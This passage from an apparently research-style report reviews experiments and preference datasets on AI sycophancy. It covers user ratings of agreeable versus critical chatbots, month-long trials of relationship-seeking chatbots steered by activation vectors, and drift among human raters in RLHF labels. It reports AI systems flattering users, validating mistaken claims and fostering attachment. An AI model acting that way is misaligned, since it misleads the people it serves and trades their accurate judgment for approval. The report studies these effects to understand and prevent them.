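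The results on personal conflicts seem to differ, but they come from a weaker test. Stanford University reports that participants called both of Cheng's chatbots objective at the same rate, and suggests that they could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. That rate, 7% for one chatbot and 8% for the other, counts only people who happened to mention objectivity or fairness in a written reflection. Rathje and colleagues asked every participant about bias.

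Their third experiment separated the effect of an answer's facts from the effect of its validation. Some chatbots used facts to argue, while others only validated or disagreed. According to Hedrih, one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. If this holds more widely, a developer could remove much of the slant from an assistant's facts without losing much of what users like about it. It also means that enjoyment ratings may reveal little about whether an answer misled the person.

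### Making an ordinary assistant more agreeable

Most of these comparisons are between an agreeing chatbot and a critical one. But a developer deciding how to change an existing assistant needs to know how people would rate a slightly franker or slightly more agreeable version of it.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain tested both directions. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees.

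On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Unlike the critical chatbot in the experiments on personal conflicts, the accuracy-first version had instructions to stay respectful and to disagree only when appropriate. People may still have disliked its manner more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both.

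Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small preference for more sycophancy. The more sycophantic of the two was far less reliable. In a separate test in which a user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, it ended up with the right answer 9% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 82% for the accuracy-first one.

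*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had a much larger sample of 1,510 Americans. Each participant did ten tasks from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The first was designed to resemble ChatGPT, and the second had extra instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning. Even with the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

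Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this could be due to chance. About 65% of all requests were for the same chatbot. Each request had a small chance of being carried out, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. Sycophancy made only a tiny difference on each measure, and the choice of model mattered more. People rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o.

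Conlon and Schwardmann also measured how the advice affected people's decisions. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, so the advice moved people away from their initial leanings even though it favoured those leanings. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% thought that sycophantic advice would widen the gap. The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap.

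People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than people who used it less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users expect an assistant to take their side, so they give its support less weight. If the café owner knows that her assistant praises every plan, she learns little from its praise but a lot from a single mention of the missing wages. This explanation fits the data but is hard to confirm, because frequent users may differ from other people in many ways. For instance, they found the chatbots more useful and may have paid more attention to them.

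### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement about what people prefer comes from the choice of chatbots to compare.

| Study | Subject | Comparison | Ratings of the more agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Endorsing or condemning the user | Higher quality, more trusted, more wish to return |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | Validating or questioning the user's views | More enjoyable, less biased |
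| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Policy questions | Ordinary or accuracy-first | More respectful, satisfying and trustworthy |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Policy questions | Sycophantic or ordinary | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic and other decisions | More sycophantic or ordinary | Slightly less useful and enjoyable |

People gave lower ratings to chatbots that challenged them, but making an ordinary assistant more agreeable did not raise its ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing assistants may already be close to the level of validation users like best. If so, training on ratings would make an assistant more agreeable only until it reached that level. Agreement would keep rising only if users came to prefer more of it, which is what step 3 of the loop proposes.

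Their survey of other models is consistent with this. They sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, and every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Since 2024, however, newer models have been no more one-sided than older ones. A strong feedback loop should have made them more one-sided, unless developers' efforts against sycophancy offset the effect.

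The studies also seem to disagree about whether agreement distorts people's judgment, but both found that a more agreeable chatbot leaves people closer to where they started. Only Conlon and Schwardmann included a group with no chatbot. Without one, Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether agreement made people surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure. If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out their no-chat group, they would have found only that the more sycophantic chatbot left people with opposite leanings 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did, and they might have concluded that sycophancy drives people apart.

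The subject probably matters too. Rathje and colleagues did have a control group, and their agreeing chatbots still made political attitudes more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann note, however, that the standard models in those experiments had no effect. Someone who has hurt a relative has more reason to defend a first judgment than someone estimating a tax bill, because they have a self-image to protect. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, but deciding how much money to give a stranger is a mild test of that motive. They acknowledge that agreement may have stronger effects when the subject is tied to people's identity. The café owner's question combines both kinds of subject, since her accounts have a right answer but the second café is her own idea.

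The experiments also differ in how many chatbots each person used. Participants in the experiments on personal conflicts used only one, so they had nothing to compare it with, like a user who presses thumbs up on a single answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked to both of their chatbots several times, and flattery may appeal less once people have talked to a less flattering alternative. Still, rating whole conversations differs from choosing between two answers. Existing rating datasets give more direct evidence about such choices, as does the choice among three chatbot styles that Ibrahim and colleagues offered people.

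### Whether the liking came before the assistant

These experiments support step 1, at least when agreement is compared with criticism, but they don't show that assistants created the preference for agreement. People enjoyed flattery long before chatbots existed. In the experiment on who wrote the reply, agreement raised ratings even though half the participants believed they were reading a person's advice.

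The preference for agreement may come partly from earlier use of AI assistants, since most participants in 2025 and 2026 had probably used them before. A researcher who measures each person's preference only once cannot tell how much of it existed before that use.

If using agreeable assistants makes people fonder of agreement, frequent users should rate it higher than occasional users do. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the effect of agreement on ratings depended on participants' traits, including how much they used AI, and found no significant differences. This is only weak evidence against step 3, because a few hundred people per condition are too few to detect a modest difference between groups, and people who find flattery irritating may have stopped using assistants.

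Conlon and Schwardmann found that frequent users moved further from their leanings, which is also a little reassuring, but this finding concerns decisions, not ratings. After months of praise, the café owner might learn to ignore the praise when deciding about the second café but still press thumbs up because she enjoys it. The chatbots' effect on decisions also did not change noticeably between the first and last of the ten tasks. This is evidence against a shift within an hour, but the suspected loop would operate over months.

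## Experiments over several weeks on whether exposure changes what people want

Two large trials have randomly assigned people to different chatbots and followed them for weeks. One used a sycophantic chatbot, and the other used chatbots designed to form relationships. In both, exposure made people want to turn to AI more. But neither trial tested whether exposure made people prefer agreement to criticism, and in the second, the friendlier chatbots became less appealing as people used them.

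### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States between January and April 2026. All their chatbots used the same GPT-4o model. The sycophantic version had standing instructions to be sycophantic. The neutral version had no instructions about whose side to take, but because ordinary models already tend to side with the user, a model then removed any validating language from its answers. For the challenging version, the team inserted a hidden exchange in which the user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

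The team assigned the main study's 1,364 participants to one of these three chatbots or to no chatbot. The chatbot users were to have 12 conversations over three weeks about personal problems from a list of 16. These were situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so uncritical support could do real harm. About 84% of the chatbot users completed all 12 sessions, and dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbots, so differences in who stayed are less likely to explain the results.

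By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Sycophancy narrowed the gap between these two likelihoods by 0.19 standard deviations. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random user of the sycophantic chatbot would lean further towards AI than a random user from the comparison group about 55% of the time. Sycophancy also left people slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the sessions.

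The sycophantic chatbot made people feel neither better nor worse over the three weeks than the other two did. Its effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties, agreeable personalities or high prior trust in AI advice. The team also measured intellectual humility, self-enhancement (seeing oneself in a flattering light) and how well people felt other humans understood them, but did not base their conclusions on these outcomes.

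The trial has no clean baseline for the shift in where people seek advice. The weekly question was about the participant's own chatbot, so people without one could not answer it, and the question before the trial was about AI chatbots in general. The result therefore compares one chatbot with another and does not show how large a shift three weeks of any AI use caused.

It is also a change in which adviser people prefer, which is different from a change in which answer they prefer. The café owner might start asking her assistant about the second café instead of her sister, and still choose the answer that points out the missing wages. The shift could still contribute to the suspected loop indirectly, because she would hear praise from the assistant more often and frank advice from her sister less often, and would have more chances to rate the assistant's answers.

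Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a similar shift in a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to discuss personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who could talk about anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal topics.

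People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to prefer it afterwards, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of extra validation. The team did not vary validation, however, and people who bring more problems to a chatbot give it more feelings to validate. The analysis kept only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed tasks or surveys, so the results describe fairly committed users.

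This preference may arise partly because people learn that a chatbot can provide the kind of support they already wanted. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people share an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Those who talked to the AI rated its emotional support about one point higher than they had expected to. Afterwards, 70.1% of them chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

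### After one conversation

The other studies by Ibrahim and colleagues measured immediate reactions. In one, 391 people rated a conversation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one gave them the emotional support and boost to self-esteem that people usually associate with friends and family. The ratings showed no detectable difference by how often people already used AI. Cheng and colleagues found a similar null result, and both are weak evidence against step 3.

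In another study, 592 people named someone they would normally go to with a problem, discussed the problem with a chatbot, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need 0.18 standard deviations more effort to make the person understand them. This is the most direct sign in these studies that an agreeable chatbot can make other conversations look worse by comparison. But it concerns the effort of being understood, not hearing criticism, and nobody checked whether the real conversations were harder.

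A separate group of 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. If the rest were split equally between the other two, the Bradley-Terry rule implies that people would choose the sycophantic chatbot over either one about 71% of the time in a direct comparison. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

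This preference for sycophancy is stronger than in the experiments where making an ordinary assistant more agreeable did not improve its ratings, probably because the neutral chatbot used for comparison here was plainer than an ordinary assistant.

### Liking and wanting over a month

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with chatbots that seek a relationship with the user.

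The trials involved 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. Of these, 2,028 entered a trial with a short conversation every weekday for four weeks, and 1,506 had a single session and returned about a month later. The chatbots differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user by showing personality, humour and simulated emotion, claiming experiences of their own, disclosing things about themselves and expressing investment in the user.

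To set the dose, the team used a steering vector. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it transforms in a series of layers. Adding a fixed list of numbers *v* at one layer pushes the model's answers in a particular direction:

$$h' = h + s\,v$$

Here *h* is the original list and *s* is the dose. (Kirk and colleagues write the dose as λ, but this report uses λ for the KL penalty.) The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Negative doses made the model colder and more formal, and a dose of 0 left it unchanged.

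To find *v*, the team took thousands of pairs of answers to the same message, with one answer *y*⁺ that sought a relationship and one answer *y*⁻ that avoided it. They trained *v* to increase

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y^+|h+v)}{\pi(y^+|h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-|h+v)}{\pi(y^-|h)}$$

which is large when adding the vector makes the relationship-seeking answer more likely and the other less likely. They also trained the reverse, so that subtracting *v* favours the answer that avoids a relationship. Only *v* changed during this training, and the model itself stayed the same.

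Written instructions could have produced similar personalities, but users can override them during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. With written instructions, people in a month-long trial who disliked their chatbot's manner could have changed it, and so changed the exposure the trial was meant to control.

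After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the avoiding ones. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions any more helpful, and this did not change over the month.

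Wanting did not fade in the same way. Each week, people rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder on average, and their sadness increased faster. At the end of the month, their intentions to seek AI companionship in future were also nearly 6 points stronger, after the team adjusted for their earlier intentions. A single session had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later.

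Liking and wanting also diverged within individuals. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting increased while enjoyment declined. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern. A larger group, 45% of participants, both enjoyed the chatbot more and felt sadder about parting. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access and some paid work. Reactions to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o showed that distress at losing a chatbot can be real, but one question about sadness is a limited measure of wanting.

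The distinction between liking and wanting affects which data would feed the suspected loop. A thumbs-up right after an answer is closer to a measure of liking, and a return visit to a measure of wanting. If agreement works as relationship-seeking did, a developer who trains on ratings would see agreement's advantage shrink among experienced users. A developer who chooses the version that keeps the most users could still favour a chatbot that people want more over time, even as they enjoy it less.

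Kirk and colleagues conclude that training data from single interactions overstates how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot in the long run. If so, ratings from inexperienced raters could make an assistant too friendly without any change in the raters' preferences, and their later ratings would partly correct this.

### What a trend in ratings can show

Step 3 concerns people who have spent weeks being praised. Tracking how people rate a challenging chatbot over several weeks does not test it, because those people have spent the time being challenged. Rising ratings would suggest that they are getting used to disagreement, and falling ratings that they are losing patience with it. Such impatience would make frank assistants harder to sell, but it would not show that agreeable assistants make people less tolerant of criticism.

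The rising ratings of the relationship-avoiding chatbots are still encouraging. People's opinions of a plainer assistant improved with time, so a developer who switched to a plainer style might face less resistance after a month than on the first day. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) also provides a little evidence on repeated disagreement. Among its 55 expert users, the number of times an AI had disagreed with them did not predict whether they later accepted its advice. A study that small could easily miss a modest effect, and accepting advice is different from rating it highly.

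The two trends also conflict with the drift rule in Wei and colleagues' model. Under that rule, people come to prefer whatever they see, so ratings should have risen for every chatbot. In the trial, ratings rose for the relationship-avoiding chatbots but fell for the relationship-seeking ones, as if each group had got used to its chatbot and the strong first impressions had worn off.

Ratings can also rise for simpler reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, reports that people found their chatbot more useful over successive sessions and took its advice more often, whether or not it was personalised. Familiarity alone could produce that. People may also change how they use a rating scale. Someone who has talked to one chatbot for a month may rate each conversation against what she has come to expect from it, so a 60 in week four may not reflect the same opinion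 as a 60 in week one.

### The dose that people liked best

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of about 0.5, and the strongest relationship-seeking version scored lower on each. The authors compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They suggest that people don't accept a chatbot that displays a lot of emotion or claims to have lived through things. They did not test this explanation, but their checks make it unlikely that people were simply reacting to less coherent answers.

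*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports a similar peak for agreement itself, comparing answers at five levels from critical and neutral through affirmative to sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic". Participants recognised the higher levels as more sycophantic. They generally rated the affirmative answers, which supported the user but kept some balance and analysis, as the warmest. In most conditions, warmth ratings fell again at the sycophantic levels.

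Once an assistant reaches such a peak, the loop can continue only if exposure moves the peak higher. Kirk and colleagues also placed 100 real models from 2023 to 2025 on their scale. Models became more relationship-seeking over those years, and the typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, just below the most appealing dose. Developers moving towards a fixed peak would produce the same trend, so it could have occurred without any change in what people want.

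Results about relationship-seeking may not carry over to agreement, because a warm assistant can still disagree. It could tell the café owner, as a friend would, that it is worried about the missing wages, while a cold assistant could approve her plan in a single dry sentence. In half of the trial's conversations, people debated British policies with a chatbot that always argued for the policy, whatever the user thought.

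Warmth and agreement are hard to separate in practice. Raising the steering dose from −1.5 to 1.5 increased the model's score on a standard sycophancy test from 36.9% to 88.6%. The trials used a narrower range of doses, but their friendlier chatbots probably also agreed more. The trials therefore cannot show whether people got used to the warmth, the agreement or the combination.

### Four ways exposure could change ratings

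Several psychological mechanisms could be at work, and they do not all push in the direction that the hypothesis needs.

| Mechanism | Ratings of praise | Ratings of criticism | Preference for praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation: repeated praise gives less pleasure | Fall | Little change | Weakens |
| Contrast: criticism feels harsher after weeks of praise | Little change | Fall | Strengthens |
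| Habit: people return to a familiar assistant, whether or not they enjoy it | Little change | Little change | Unchanged, but regular users supply more of the ratings |
| Tiring of praise: people stop believing praise that never varies | Fall | Rise | Weakens |

Only contrast produces step 3 directly. The evidence for it is that people expected more effort from a friend after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) proposes a version for self-image, in which people who are constantly praised come to accept the praise uncritically and disregard feedback that contradicts it. This prediction is theoretical, however, and it mixes a change in taste with a change in belief.

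*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes a similar prediction, but about exposure to distressing material. It predicts that the longer raters have to read such material, the more strongly they will prefer validating answers. If raters' preference for validation did rise over a long project, the strain of the work could explain the rise just as well as the assistant's agreeableness could.

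The evidence is strongest for habituation, since ratings of relationship-seeking chatbots fell over time. Habituation could also make people want stronger praise to get the same effect, but the low ratings at the highest dose are evidence against this, at least over a month.

The evidence on habit is mixed. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people tended to stay with whichever kind of partner they had just talked to, even if they had originally asked for the other kind. But an earlier trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), found little habit once the researchers stopped asking people to chat. In the four weeks after the study, only 22% of the participants who had used a companion chatbot used it again, while 62% of those who had played word games kept playing.

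Some users do tire of praise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who decided ChatGPT's feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position, and who lost motivation when they realised their confidence came from flattery. Others valued the validation and described it as healing. Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that experienced users discount an assistant's support fits the first group. The café owner could belong to either group, depending on whether she notices that her assistant praises all her plans.

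These mechanisms can operate at the same time, and an average may hide them. If half the raters habituate and the other half become more sensitive to criticism, the overall preference for praise may barely change while individual raters' preferences diverge.

### The missing comparison

None of these trials, and apparently no other published experiment, asked both people who had used an agreeable assistant for weeks and people who had not to judge the same answers. Ibrahim and colleagues came close by assigning one group a chatbot for three weeks and letting a different group choose between the three styles. If they had also offered that choice to the first group at the end of the three weeks, they could have seen whether users of the sycophantic chatbot picked sycophancy more often than the rest.

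The closest experiment to such a test lasted about an hour. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people talk with a chatbot about whether economic growth helps the environment. Each person's chatbot agreed with them, opposed them or gave both sides. Each person then discussed the same question with a human who followed a script, disagreed for about ten minutes and gradually moved towards a consensus. The human did not know which chatbot the person had used.

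People who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement with the human in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. If a little agreement made people intolerant of disagreement, the first group should have pushed back the most, but open disagreement was rare in all three groups, at 11–14%. People may have copied the chatbot's agreeable manner, as the team suggests, and polite words do not show how much they enjoyed the argument.

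The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because Song and colleagues treated 502 exchanges as independent although each person contributed about six. If exchanges by the same person had a correlation of, say, 0.2, the usual correction for clustering would raise the overall p-value from 0.013 to about 0.18.

Among participants with a good impression of the human, most of those who had first talked to the opposing chatbot praised the human's reasoning, while those who had talked to the agreeing or balanced chatbot more often mentioned friendliness. The numbers are small, but a few minutes of opposition may have changed the standard that people applied to the next speaker. The agreeing and balanced groups responded alike, so there is no sign that agreement itself changed the standard.

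A test of step 3 also needs the unexposed group because people's choices vary even without exposure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose a researcher follows 100 people who chose the correction over the praise before using an agreeable assistant. If about 30 of them no longer choose it a month later, the assistant may not have caused any of the change. The unexposed group would show how many people change their answer without using an agreeable assistant.

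The experiment would have to be large. With about 340 people in each group, roughly the size of the groups in the main study by Ibrahim and colleagues, and one choice per person, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points. They would easily detect a shift of 20 points, like the café owner's, but would probably miss a shift of 3 points, which could still change an assistant considerably under strong optimisation.

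## Preference datasets and the drift of paid raters

The labels that developers train on record real choices, so they allow a direct test of step 1, whether raters favour agreement. Public datasets are enough for this test, but they rarely include the records needed to test step 4, whether labels from raters whose preferences have changed enter later rounds of training.

### What raters chose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* provided the early evidence in 2023 by analyzing Anthropic's helpfulness labels. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen when the others were equal. It predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion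 parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. An effect of that size still matters in training. Raising the chance from 50% to 56% increases the reward difference by 0.24, which multiplies the odds that the trained model gives the favoured answer by about 11 if the KL penalty λ is 0.1.

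The same team also tested 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that convincingly supported the misconception and one that corrected and explained it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. These workers were judging replies to someone else, so those who chose the false answer probably did so because it persuaded them, not because they wanted someone to agree with them.

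The analysis of 15,000 pairs did not separate agreement with correct users from agreement with mistaken ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, uses a two-stage AI grader to make this distinction. The grader first identifies each claim the user makes and labels it valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or a matter of religion or values. It also judges how open the user seems to criticism and how much harm a wrong reply could do.

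The grader then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). It counts agreement as inappropriate only if the answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Enthusiastic praise for the café owner's plan would score 6 whether or not she had counted her wages, but it would be inappropriate only if she had left them out.

The Meta team applied this method to three datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, from the public voting site now called Arena; and Community Alignment, in which people in five countries chose among four answers. The table compares each preferred answer with an answer it beat. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out pairs in which the answers were equally validating.

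| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Preferred answer less validating | Gap (points) | More validating answer won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The Meta researchers call the overall preference for validation weak, partly because ties are common. But a reward model learns little about validation from pairs of equally validating answers, so the pairs that differ matter most. In two of the three datasets, the more validating answer won 59% of those pairs, about the same advantage as the agreeing chatbot had in the live chats by Cheng and colleagues. This comparison does not control for other features, so the more validating answer may have won for other reasons, such as being clearer.

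Much of the preference for validation was reasonable. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed more when users were wrong. For invalid claims about morality or other people, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, one of the largest in the study, but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim and seemed open to correction, they preferred the less validating answer by 3.5 points.

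Raters may have taught models to agree by marking down mistaken disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two answers wrongly agreed with the user, that answer won about 55% of the time. When only one wrongly pushed back, that answer lost about 74% of the time. Raters are right to mark down an assistant that disputes something true, but a reward model that cannot distinguish true claims from false ones may learn from those labels to penalize disagreement in general.

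The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test cases, and in all 24 mismatches it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not. Two other AI graders agreed with it on which answer was more validating, or that the answers tied, in only 54% and 61% of pairs. But all three graders found that preferred answers were more validating on average in every dataset.

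Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF labels before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the preference for validation in that dataset can't be the result of months spent with a popular assistant, although the workers had been talking to Anthropic's own models. The two newer datasets do not show a larger gap, but the three projects used different raters, prompts and instructions, so this doesn't show that preferences stayed stable. Measuring a trend requires giving raters the same kind of comparison repeatedly.

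### Repeating a comparison to detect drift

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a check for "labeler drift" among people hired to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers worried about drift as new raters joined and existing ones gained experience. In most batches, they included some comparisons between summaries written by the posters themselves and summaries by a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. A change over time in the share of raters who preferred the human summaries would have suggested that the raters' standards were moving. The share stayed roughly constant, within noise.

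The check can detect a large shift during a project. If raters went from choosing one kind of summary 40% of the time to 60%, about 95 comparisons in each of two batches would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% with the same probability would take about 4,400 comparisons in each batch, and more if raters' judgments are correlated. The rate can also stay constant while raters' tastes change in other ways. A summary of a stranger's post does not agree or disagree with the rater, so this comparison would not have revealed a growing preference for agreement.

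The check also misses any shift that ends before the check begins. Suppose a developer hires raters who used to choose praise over correction 40% of the time but, after six months of using an agreeable assistant, choose it 60% of the time. The rate will be 60% in every batch, and the developer will conclude that nothing has changed. To detect the shift, the developer needs either labels from before the raters used the assistant or a group of raters who haven't used it.

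Old datasets could supply part of that baseline. A developer could ask today's raters to judge pairs from HH-RLHF and see whether they choose the validating answer more often than the original raters did. The new raters would need the original instructions, and even then a difference could reflect who the raters are or higher expectations of AI in general.

### Rising standards on a public voting site

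*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that expectations of AI did rise on Chatbot Arena. The study covers about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, each comparing two fixed model versions. Voters could pick either answer, declare a tie or say that both were bad, and they learned which models they had judged only after voting.

For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall average share of 17.1%. The rise persisted when the team controlled for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts and for changes to the site. But in 2024, which accounts for most of the votes, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start. The estimated trend was zero, with a standard error of 0.13 points a month.

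A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so raters can adopt a stricter standard and still prefer the same responses, even as they give more thumbs-down labels. Chen and colleagues warn that an absolute label, such as a thumbs-down, does not mean the same in 2024 as it did in 2023, so developers who pool labels from both years for training are mixing standards.

Among voters whom the team could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, so the change was not only due to who voted. (The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people.) Newcomers were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. If new raters arrive with changed standards, hiring them will not restore the old standards.

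These votes do not test step 3. The public log does not include the text of the answers or which other assistants voters had used, so no one can check whether voters became fonder of agreement. The stronger model in a pair is not necessarily the more agreeable one, and its share of wins could stay flat while voters' taste for agreement changed. A growing taste for validation might have contributed to the "both are bad" votes, if voters had got used to newer models that validated them more.

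Voters did not judge models more harshly after seeing a strong one in the previous comparison. If preferences for agreement work similarly, a single flattering conversation may have little effect on them, and an experiment would have to expose people to flattery for much longer.

Chen and colleagues also show how to correct for a shared drift. Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 appeared to get worse, with their "both are bad" votes rising by 1.40 points a month on average. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that from the model's own results, which reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month.

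The correction works because the drift affected all the models in much the same way. A growing taste for agreement would instead raise the ratings of agreeable answers and lower those of frank ones, and an average over ordinary pairs could hide both changes. To detect this, developers would need reference pairs with fixed wording, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them.

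### Labels can change when tastes do not

A developer who found a shift on such pairs would have to check whether the raters' instructions had changed. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how much training and question design affect labels. People compared short drives in a simple game, where a vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People can judge a drive by its total points or by how far the driving fell short of the best possible play, and the two methods can rank the same pair of drives in opposite order.

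Training people to use one of these rules, or showing them the numbers it depends on, brought their choices close to that rule. Rewording the question had a weaker effect that was significant only in some settings. People's labels changed even though the points system, and so the goals of the game, stayed the same. When the team asked trained people to apply their rule in a new game, the effect disappeared, possibly because the task was tiring.

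The game is very different from a conversation about a café, but its lesson for an audit still applies. If a developer starts telling raters to reward "supportive" answers, praise may win more often the next day even if what raters want for themselves hasn't changed. Training can also counteract drift among paid raters, though ordinary users who press thumbs up get no such guidance. Stiennon and colleagues regularly gave their raters feedback and dismissed the worst performers, which may have helped keep the preference rate constant.

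Instructions affect AI judges too. The Meta team trained copies of a small Llama model on scores from AI judges. Each judge's rubric emphasised either a value, such as supportiveness or social harmony, or its opposite. One rubric for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". Models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. The rate was higher for all 20 values, but the team had chosen those values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy.

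Tiredness can change labels within hours. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) identified nine people in an image-labelling project who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. The team chose them for that decline, so they are not typical. Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose share of healthy cases cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

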